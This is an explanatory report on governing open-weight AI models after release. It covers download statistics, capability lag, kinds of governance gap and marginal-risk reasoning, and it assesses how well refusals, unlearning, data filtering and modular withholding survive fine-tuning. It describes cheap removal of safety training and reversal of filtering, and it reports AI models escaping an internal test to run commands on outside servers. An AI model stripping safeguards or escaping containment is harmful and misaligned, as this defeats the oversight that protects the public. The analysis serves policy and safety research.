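# Governing open-weight AI models after release, and which gaps are structural

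## What an open-weight release is, and who can still act after it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download. Well-known examples are DeepSeek's language models and those in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama series. Developers also release image, video and speech models this way. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and the public can use it only through an app or a paid connection. Most ways of supervising an AI system assume that somebody controls the computers it runs on, but after an open-weight release nobody controls all of them. People disagree about how much of the resulting difficulty comes from the nature of copied files and how much from rules that nobody has written or enforced. The answer depends on what the developer releases and who can still act afterward.

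### What a downloader gets

A language model turns the text it receives into lists of numbers, combines these through many layers with its own stored numbers, called weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly to improve the predictions. The trained weights are a file, and its size is the number of weights, or parameters, times the storage each one takes. A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 54 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. The largest open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese press account of a report by Hugging Face. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up about 5.6 terabytes.

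Hugging Face is the main download platform, a site that stores and distributes weights; ModelScope is another. Each model's page there is a repository. Someone who has downloaded the files can run the model on their own machine or a rented one, with no connection to the developer. They can also study the weights, change them and pass the result on. Five techniques come up constantly:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, which changes the weights.
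- An adapter is a small file of extra weights that alters the model's behaviour while the original file stays as it was.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- Quantization stores each weight less precisely, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware at some cost in accuracy.
- Distillation trains a second model on the outputs of a first.

A model made from another model's weights is a derivative. Each generation of reuse is a derivation step, and these steps form a chain or network called a lineage. A distilled model imitates its teacher model but contains none of the teacher's weights, so it falls outside the lineage in the strict sense.

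Many people never download the developer's own files. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models for easier use accounted for over 22% of downloads in the last year of that period. Among the most popular models, quantized models made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before.

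Most open-weight models are not open source in the stricter sense, although they are popularly called that. A strictly open-source model also comes with its training code and data, or at least, under the Open Source Initiative's definition, with sufficiently detailed information about the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them meets the data requirement. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Without that data, outsiders can test what a model does but cannot look up what it learned from. The missing data makes no difference to loss of control, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and change it.

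### What the developer can no longer do

When a developer hosts its own model, every prompt and answer passes through its servers. This lets the developer monitor how people use the model, limit what they do with it, refuse a particular user, update the model for everyone, and withdraw it. The developer loses this control over copies that others download.

Watching ends because the prompt now goes only to a machine that someone else controls. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, state the consequence without softening it: the developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse to its source. Their document carries some weight on this point, because its co-author Z.ai publishes the GLM models, among the strongest open-weight models there are. (The other partner, Concordia AI, is a social enterprise that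 works on AI safety.)

Limits on use mostly depend on software that runs alongside the model, such as a cap on requests or a classifier (a smaller program that screens prompts and answers). Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that software. The weights do retain the cautious behavior instilled by training, but further training can often remove it.

A developer that hosts its model can refuse a user by closing their account, but a downloaded model runs without an account. Some developers gate the repository, requiring visitors to accept conditions or share their details before downloading. Longpre and colleagues found such gates on about 3.6% of downloads. Each person has to pass the gate only once, and can then upload the files elsewhere, with or without the original licence.

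To update a hosted model, the developer replaces it on its servers, and users get the new version with their next request. For downloaded copies, the developer can only publish a correction, and Tse and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees users will adopt it. They add that when many applications are built on a few base models, one uncorrected flaw can cause related failures in all those applications.

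A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo that release. Deleting the repository only stops new downloads from that page, and every existing copy still works.

None of this applies to the developer's own hosted service, if it has one. Z.ai and DeepSeek both sell access to models whose weights they also give away. They keep all five powers over those customers, but a customer who dislikes the supervision can switch to a copy of the model run elsewhere.

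### Why people want the weights

The control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights is often what users want. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts it as a benefit that a provider cannot change or retire a model its users depend on. Open weights also let outside researchers check a developer's claims against the model itself. A hospital or bank can keep its data on its own premises, and a model can run without an internet connection. Some research is impossible without open weights, above all the study of what happens inside a model. At the latest editions of the three main machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered papers that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*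 (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. Open models also compete on price. On one software-engineering test in the same summary, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average cost of $3.99, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. Governments that do not want to depend on a few foreign firms can adapt an open model to local data and run it on domestic hardware under their own law. Hugging Face (2026) links this motive to national programmes in South Korea and Switzerland.

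### Who can still act

Many others can still act after the developer loses control of a model. In the table below, an "inference provider" is a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it.

| Actor | Levers it still holds | What lies beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publishes fixes and warnings; decides what its next release contains | Copies that others already hold |
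| Modifier, who makes a derivative | Keeps or strips the safeguards; records the parent model | Other people's derivatives |
| Download platform | Removes or gates a repository; asks uploaders to name the parent model | Copies on other sites and private drives |
| Inference provider or cloud company | Screens prompts where it runs the model itself; refuses customers | Users with their own hardware |
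| Deploying firm, which builds the model into a product | Adds filters and logs; chooses which version to run | Use outside its product |
| End user | Chooses the product; reports faults and harm | The model itself, unless the user also runs it |
| State | Puts legal duties on the other actors; restricts purchases and exports | People it cannot identify or compel |

These levers work best when different people fill the roles. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a small model and runs it at home is modifier, host and user at once. After the download, only the state can constrain such a person, and only if it finds out what they are doing.

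Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and skill. Everyone else has to rent that power or use a weaker model. Mozilla found that the best open model for a single server scored ten points below the top on a widely used intelligence index, and the best for a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below. Much of the use of strong open-weight models therefore runs through companies that could monitor it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight. OpenRouter's data gives only a partial picture, however. Longpre and colleagues considered its figures but decided not to use them, partly because its users and its selection of models are limited.

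Governments are turning to procurement and export rules. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe two examples from October 2026. The US Department of Homeland Security issued an order that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring government approval before anyone shares frontier models abroad, although the draft includes automatic approval for open-source technology. Brand and Lambert could not tell how the US order would apply to models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's.

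### Who makes the leading models

Most of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. In November Moonshot added Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world by parameter count according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Western developers have been more active since the summer, with releases from Meta, Nvidia, Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection. A model's nationality can be hard to define, though, since most American releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or converted versions of Chinese models, according to 腾讯科技.

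Download shares point in the same direction, though the figures differ so much that each has to be read with its method. Longpre and colleagues put China at 17.1% and the United States at 15.8% for August 2024 to August 2025, the first year in which China led. They counted every kind of model, allowed one download per user per day, and left out models more than a year old to exclude automatic traffic. They credited each download to the account that uploaded the file, so 33.8% went to unaffiliated users and 23.8% to international online groups. If such a group repackaged a Llama model, its downloads counted for the group and not for Meta. Both national shares therefore understate how many downloads were of models originally developed in each country.

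*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) instead tracks about 1,500 mainstream language models and assigns each to the country where its developer is headquartered. From November 2023 to March 2026, it counts 1.15 billion downloads for China (roughly 56%), 723 million for the United States (35%) and 163 million for Europe (8%). In March 2026, Hugging Face put China's share of the past year's downloads at 41%, but it did not explain how it treated repackaged models. Lambert and Brand's count is the most useful of these for judging whose language models people build on. Their data on derivatives also show China ahead, with Chinese models the base for 70% of new derivatives by February 2026.

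Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. A firm that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts as one download, while an automated test that downloads a small model every night adds another each time. The counts do show that downloads are concentrated in a few repositories. According to 腾讯科技, 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories account for 99.2% of its downloads, so Hugging Face could cover nearly all downloads by examining only those repositories.

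### How far behind the closed models they are

The capability gap between open and closed models matters because it determines how long a dangerous ability stays only in models whose developers can monitor use and refuse requests. Some months after a closed model shows such an ability, an open-weight model may have it too, and its developer can do neither.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyberattack skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. It also tested the models on simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break through and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then compared the release dates of open-weight and closed models with similar results. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released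 in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On the networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier in November 2025.

The evidence for the lower figure is stronger, because AISI had fewer networks than tasks and could not always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep going long enough. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for judging how attacks on a well-guarded company would go.

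General measures give similar delays. According to 凤凰网's summary of the Hugging Face report, open models reach the same scores as closed ones two to five months later. Mozilla estimates a delay of 4.4 months, based on the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% reliability. This length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so the leading closed model handles tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as the leading open model does. The gap also varies widely between fields. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

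Cyber ability may be one of the uneven fields. AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon make the same jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that Kimi K3, at least, did not make that jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new record for open-weight models, but was still far behind the leading American models at turning known browser flaws into working attacks. K3 also helped with the attacks without refusing.

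## The argument that the gaps are structural, and a way to test it

Moonshot can no longer remove Kimi K3's hacking skills from copies people have already downloaded. Many writers conclude from cases like this that rules adopted after a release cannot work. They are partly right, and setting out the argument in steps shows where.

### The argument in steps

1. A copy of the weights is identical to the original, costs almost nothing to make, and runs without help from whoever made the original.
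2. The usual controls on an AI system, such as monitoring, usage limits and updates, work only for whoever runs it.
3. Someone who wants to avoid a rule needs only one source that the rule does not cover.
4. So no rule adopted after the release can reach every copy, or stop everyone who is set on getting one.

People on both sides of the debate accept the first step. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) opposes restrictions on open models partly because weights can be copied at almost no cost and are already all over the world. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives an early example of the third step. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the restrictions proved hard to enforce, and users can always pass weights on by peer-to-peer file sharing.

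The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that some copy exists beyond the rule's reach. This is close to certain for a model with millions of downloads, but it might be false for one that a dozen known researchers downloaded before the developer withdrew it.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, use the argument to decide what developers should release in the first place. They add that after a model passes its safety tests, others can fine-tune it, merge it or strip its safeguards and upload the results, and nobody has to test those derivatives before people use them. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain therefore consider the original test result weak evidence about the models in circulation a few derivation steps later. They would keep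 the most capable models behind controlled access and leave weaker ones open. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes that the steps before a release matter more because nobody can reverse it.

Toh and Jain concede in their limitations that weights leak and that some developers will publish them regardless of the rules, so their scheme would make powerful open-weight models rarer but would not eliminate them.

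The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, takes a narrower position. It accepts that nobody can recall a released model, but finds that removing one from a download platform is still a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though not to motivated ones. The evidence for the size of that barrier is thin, because the review cites only the Hugging Face page of one model, GPT-4chan.

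A forum post from February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, puts the argument much more strongly. It argues that open models undermine most of the defences that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay on AI risk, because those defences rely on guardrails, monitoring or keeping dangerous people away from the model. For many of the most serious risks, the author writes, "we have no plan at all". Even so, the author does not support regulating open-source AI today, and wants people to look for alternatives while there is time.

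The reply this author hears most often is that much stronger closed models will neutralise whatever people do with open ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expects that such systems, working with government intelligence data, would probably discover a terrorist group using an open model to build a bioweapon. The author answers that this amounts to worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which few AI leaders publicly support and no country could impose alone. A defence that depends on a long lead also looks weak because the post puts open models only 6 to 12 months behind closed ones, and AISI's later estimate for cyberattack skills is even shorter.

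### Three claims that people run together

The argument appears in support of at least three different claims, and they do not need the same premises.

| Claim | What it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can govern the model after release | Steps 1 to 3, plus the assumption that a rule fails unless it reaches everyone | A rule that reduces harm although some copies escape it |
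| The developer cannot govern the model, but others can | Steps 1 and 2, plus someone else with a useful lever | A way for developers to control downloaded copies, or proof that nobody else has a lever |
| Today's institutions do not govern the model | None of the steps, only facts about laws, budgets and enforcement | A rule already in force that people obey |

CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report from a European think tank, shows how easy it is to confuse these claims. One sentence of its summary says that released models "cannot be contained", which sounds like the first claim. The next sentence refers to what "existing regulations" and safeguards cannot contain, which is closer to the third. A reader could conclude from the failure of current law that no law would help.

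The first claim is too strong, because some of the most useful rules don't apply to the model itself. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, and the check works the same way whichever model, if any, the customer used to design the order. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that specialised hosting companies know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Both measures can prevent harm even though neither covers every copy of a model.

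Tse and colleagues hold the second claim. They say an open-weight release moves the capacity for oversight from the developer to the people and companies downstream. That fairly describes who can oversee a model after release, but it doesn't show that anyone is doing so.

Two publications support the third claim. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found no established norms for dividing responsibility for safety between the developer of an open model and its users. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said it was still unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. Copying doesn't cause this uncertainty, and a legislature could settle it, for instance by tying responsibility to control.

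### Four kinds of gap

From here on, the test for each gap is what it would take to close it. This test is a working tool, not an established classification, and it has four possible answers.

- A structural gap would remain even if everyone whom the authorities can identify and compel did what they asked, using any method that weights allow. Someone may have saved a model on an offline drive without anyone knowing. No order to delete the model will reach that drive.
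- An institutional gap would close if somebody required, funded or enforced a method that already exists. A download platform can make uploaders name the parent model of a derivative. If it leaves this optional, the missing records are an institutional gap.
- A technical gap would close with a method that is conceivable but does not yet work well enough. The main example is a durable safeguard, a protection in the weights that still works after others have modified the model. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of fine-tuning often remove current ones, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open how effective they will ultimately be.
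- A coordination gap would close only if rival states or companies acted together. One country may demand safety tests before release while a developer in another publishes an equally capable model without them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest for this reason: the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them.

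One task can involve several kinds of gap. The durable safeguard is again an example. Someone with the weights, enough computing power and the right data can in principle train almost any ability back into a model, so complete protection is impossible, and that part of the gap is structural. But the cost of removing a safeguard is a technical matter, and raising it from $200 to several million dollars would exclude most people.

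The categories can also be hard to tell apart in practice. A coordination gap looks structural to a single government, which cannot compel a foreign developer to do anything. People who call a gap technical are predicting that somebody will find the missing method, and if decades of work produced nothing, it would be reasonable to reclassify the gap as structural.

### Which users a rule stops

The importance of a structural gap depends on how many people get through it and who they are. Suppose a rule covers the sources from which a share *r* of users get a model, and a share *s* of the people it blocks find another source. Two groups then keep access: the people whose source the rule never covered (1 − *r* of all users) and the blocked people who found another source (*rs*).

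Share who keep access = (1 − r) + r × s

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the rule covers 95% of sources (r = 0.95). If only one blocked person in ten finds another source (s = 0.1), the share who keep access is 0.05 + 0.095, or 14.5%. If nine in ten do (s = 0.9), the share under the same rule and coverage is 0.05 + 0.855, or 90.5%.

Extending the rule to the last few sources would not change this much. With full coverage, 10% of the first group and 90% of the second would still have access. Each extra percentage point of coverage reduces access by 1 − s points, which is 0.9 points in the first group and 0.1 in the second. The same effort would reduce determined people's access more if it made other sources harder to find or use.

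Suppose that 1,000 people want a model for some harmful purpose. Of these, 980 are casual users with s = 0.1, and 20 are determined users with s = 0.9. After the rule takes effect, about 142 casual users and 18 determined ones still have access, a total drop of 84%. Whether the rule works depends on which users lawmakers want to stop. If the harm is fake sexual images of classmates, the rule works, because each user who gives up means fewer victims. If the harm is a biological weapon, a single determined user may be enough, and 18 of the 20 remain.

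Real values of *s* depend partly on skill and money. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published tricks for getting round safeguards;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully;
- well-resourced actors, whose means are comparable to the original developer's.

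They stress that these types interact. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and upload the result, which ordinary users can then download without any skill of their own. In the formula, that upload raises *s* for ordinary users. Removing the modified model from the popular platforms lowers *s* for them again, but hardly lowers it for the team that made the model.

Knowledge and convenience also matter. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a malicious user may not know that a more helpful model exists, and that switching can be hard, especially from a closed model to an open one that needs its own hardware. The paper is about companies that compare themselves with rivals, but the same two obstacles keep *s* below 1 here.

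### Whether one more release adds much risk

A high value of *s* also supports an argument against restricting releases. If nearly everyone a rule blocks can find an equally useful model elsewhere, one more release may add little danger. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues developed this idea into a framework for open models based on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing tools and models.

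Kapoor and colleagues use a six-step method. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add risk, assesses how easily new defences could handle the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though they noted that this did not make the studies wrong.

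Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and reached opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open models let people without expertise make images of a specific person, and many of the underlying image models run on a laptop or phone. This was despite the fact that Photoshop had long made such images possible and one Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. They thought it generally unfeasible to stop the spread of the underlying general models, but considered a crackdown on models tailored for this abuse both feasible and warranted. This single kind of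 harm therefore involves both a structural gap, in controlling the general models, and an institutional one, in controlling the tailored models.

Later evidence is mixed. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They used tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and hacking challenges for cyberattacks. The resulting model was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3, which fell below the company's "High" danger level in both fields. It might slightly increase biological capabilities compared with other open-weight models. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

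That is evidence that the marginal risk is low, but it is low partly because other models were already so capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical know-how in biology, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

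On cyberattacks, the 2024 conclusion now looks out of date. Stout recounts how OpenAI's models escaped an internal test in July 2026 and ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers. Those models were not open-weight, but open models trail closed ones in cyber skills by only months. For assessing misuse, Kimi K3's standing among open-weight models matters more than the lag behind the leading American models that The Decoder reported, because closed models still have a provider who can step in.

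The most serious reply to the marginal-risk argument is that small increases add up. Suppose a developer refuses any release that would raise the risk of some harm by more than 5% over the models already available. If ten releases in a row each raise it by exactly 5%, all of them pass, but the risk ends up about 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* attributes the problem to the choice of baseline. A comparison with the world before modern AI would show the full increase, whereas a comparison with the riskiest models already available shows only the latest step. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

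Open-weight releases make the problem worse because each one permanently becomes part of the baseline that the next developer compares itself with. A company can still lower that baseline by tightening weak safeguards on a hosted model.

Companies also have an incentive to choose a convenient baseline. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks mentioned risk relative to their competitors' models. In principle, this lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. OpenAI tries to prevent that by promising in its framework to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* treats such comparisons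 as an excuse, and asks readers to imagine a careless virus laboratory with a 1% chance of causing a pandemic every month.

The objection has force, but marginal risk is still useful for deciding about a single release, because it measures what that release would change. A government deciding how much danger to accept needs the total risk, and it would be a mistake to use the marginal figure for that. A high *s* is also partly the result of earlier releases, by developers who could each say that someone else would have published anyway. This makes it largely a coordination gap, since developers could slow the rise of *s* by all holding back, but no single developer can lower it much alone.

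### Whether rules should target uses instead of models

If nobody can recall the copies, lawmakers could regulate how people use the models instead of the models themselves. Stout takes roughly this view and wants policy to concentrate on the companies that provide access to models, because they can often prevent misuse at the lowest cost. Such a company sees new accounts, payments and patterns of queries long before a regulator could. He also argues that restrictions on open models would hurt defenders. Small models that run locally may be the only affordable way to detect phishing on billions of devices, and the American defence research agency DARPA has released AI systems for finding and fixing software flaws as open source.

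The point about defenders is good, and any rule on releases has to account for the harm to them. But Stout's main example fits open-weight models poorly. It concerns the US government's allegation that Moonshot gained access to Anthropic's closed Fable model by deception and trained Kimi K3 on its answers. Anthropic ran Fable and could watch for such behaviour, whereas no provider is there to watch when someone runs downloaded weights at home.

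For that person, a rule about use mostly means punishment afterward, if the police can find them. Kapoor and colleagues were unsure how well even this would work against fake sexual images, which people can share through anonymous or encrypted channels. Uses can also be hard to classify. For example, attackers and defenders both search software for flaws, and their requests to the model may look the same.

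The choice between regulating uses and regulating models is also not a strict one. When someone has tailored a model to make sexual images of a particular person, its use is obvious, so a platform can remove it without investigating each downloader's intentions. DNA screening regulates a supplier and doesn't require anyone to assess the model or how the customer used it. Rules like these can prevent much of the damage when many people cause separate harms, or when causing harm requires something that a company has to provide. They help least against a capable person with private hardware whose first success would be catastrophic. In that case, much depends on what the weights could do at release and how hard it is to change them.

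## Building safeguards that survive modification

Users can ignore a downloaded model's external filters and later updates, so a safeguard that works without their cooperation must be built into the weights before release. Every later measure, from licence terms to takedowns, depends on the cooperation of someone downstream.

Developers have three main ways to build such a safeguard. They can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves its knowledge in place. They can try to remove the knowledge by training the model further, which researchers call unlearning. Or they can filter texts on a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

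### Refusals and unlearning

Most developers rely on refusals, which offer little protection once the weights are public. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters with their refusals intact and with them removed. They measured the share of dangerous requests each version answered and its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related science. Most of the intact Llama models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests about biology. Without refusals, the share rose to as much as 95%, and accuracy hardly changed.

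The gap between the two versions grows with model size because larger models are more accurate. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest. If both models answered 95% of dangerous requests, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the intact versions scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer who tested only intact versions would miss nearly all of the increase. The score is a rough proxy, since a model that answers harmless questions correctly may still get dangerous ones wrong.

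Specially hardened models also failed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five Llama variants with added defences, against nine kinds of modification. For every model, at least one modification produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test.

Unlearning has a similar record. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) reversed most of an unlearning method's effect with a small amount of further training. The likely reason is that unlearning suppresses knowledge without erasing it.

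### Filtering the training data

In the best-known test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the fragments of text a model reads. Some models got the full data, and others got a version without biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. The filter used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents. In its more selective version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back in the training data. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

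The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the missing subject, and about as well on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the defences added after training. Many people who fine-tune a model with no bad intent could therefore remove those defences by accident.

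The result is less impressive when measured in money. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data. Getting the data may be the larger obstacle. The harmless substitute dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost their makers over $200,000, and a dangerous dataset might take scarcer expertise to assemble. Nobody has measured how good such a dataset would need to be.

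Filtering also has limits that more computing wouldn't fix. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the information that had been filtered out along with a question, the models used it well. Someone who can find the right document may therefore not need the model to have memorised it, though the model also gives that person less help. Adding a second defence helped, but no combination the team tried withstood every test.

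Filtering also does not work for every kind of harm. Models trained on data without toxic text are not reliably harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep out precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. They also tried teaching a model false facts about the dangerous subject and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

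Another objection is that filtering can suppress any subject a developer or government dislikes. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, notes that only well-resourced actors could use filtering this way, because it requires retraining the model from scratch. When the weights are open, filtering's weakness as a safeguard also limits censorship, since others can restore what a censor removed.

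### Larger models and other subjects

O'Brien and colleagues' models were much weaker than the leading ones, so the result needed testing at other sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

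Durability depended heavily on the type of filter. Restoring medical performance took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The second figure is far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for a document filter. The two studies differ in subject, model size and unlearning method, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

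Maiwald and colleagues tested models that predict the structure and behaviour of proteins. Developers usually release these models openly, and they are small enough for many laboratories to retrain. The team trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins reduced performance on them, more so in larger models, and left performance on other proteins mostly unchanged. But restoring the main ability that filtering had weakened cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model.

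That cost did rise with model size. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, it was $1 to $1.50 for the model with 150 million parameters, about $15 for 650 million, and $47 to $79 for 3 billion. Extending the trend from the smallest to the largest of these gives very roughly $40,000 to $400,000 for a model with a trillion parameters. This is a long extrapolation from a few protein models, each trained once, and is too uncertain to plan around. But it does suggest that results from small models may understate what filtering could do in large ones.

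Rathi and Radford's results are less encouraging on this point. Their larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues' needed more. The two results are hard to compare because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so a smaller share of that much longer training run can still mean more retraining in total.

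*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the data filtering OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. It suggests that the details of a filter probably matter a great deal, and criticizes developers for rarely publishing how much data they removed or how.

### Withholding part of a model

Filtering also removes the knowledge from the developer's own commercial product. A company that wants to sell virology help to vaccine researchers but release a version without it would have to train two models. Roland and colleagues designed a method called GRAM to avoid this.

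GRAM adds a small module to the main network for each sensitive subject. When the training data is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the main network learns from it only part of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore ends up mostly in the virology module. The developer can delete that module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers.

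Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject from the training data. One training run replaced five, at about a fifth of the cost. GRAM also worked better than filtering when the data was badly labelled. When half the data had no labels, a filtered model was about as good at the withheld subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. The GRAM model with its modules deleted was about as good as an ordinary model 60% of the way through, so it still had considerable ability in those subjects.

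There is less evidence on GRAM's durability than on filtering's. GRAM resisted retraining better than unlearning did, but the test used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that more retraining would recover some of the lost ability. They also don't know how the training that later turns a raw model into an assistant would affect the separation.

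### Why durability looks better than it is

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its method as the first to withstand the paper's demanding tests. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers later found the method struggled against further training and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. More generally, *Open Technical Problems* says that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers find that the best methods resist only several hundred training steps.

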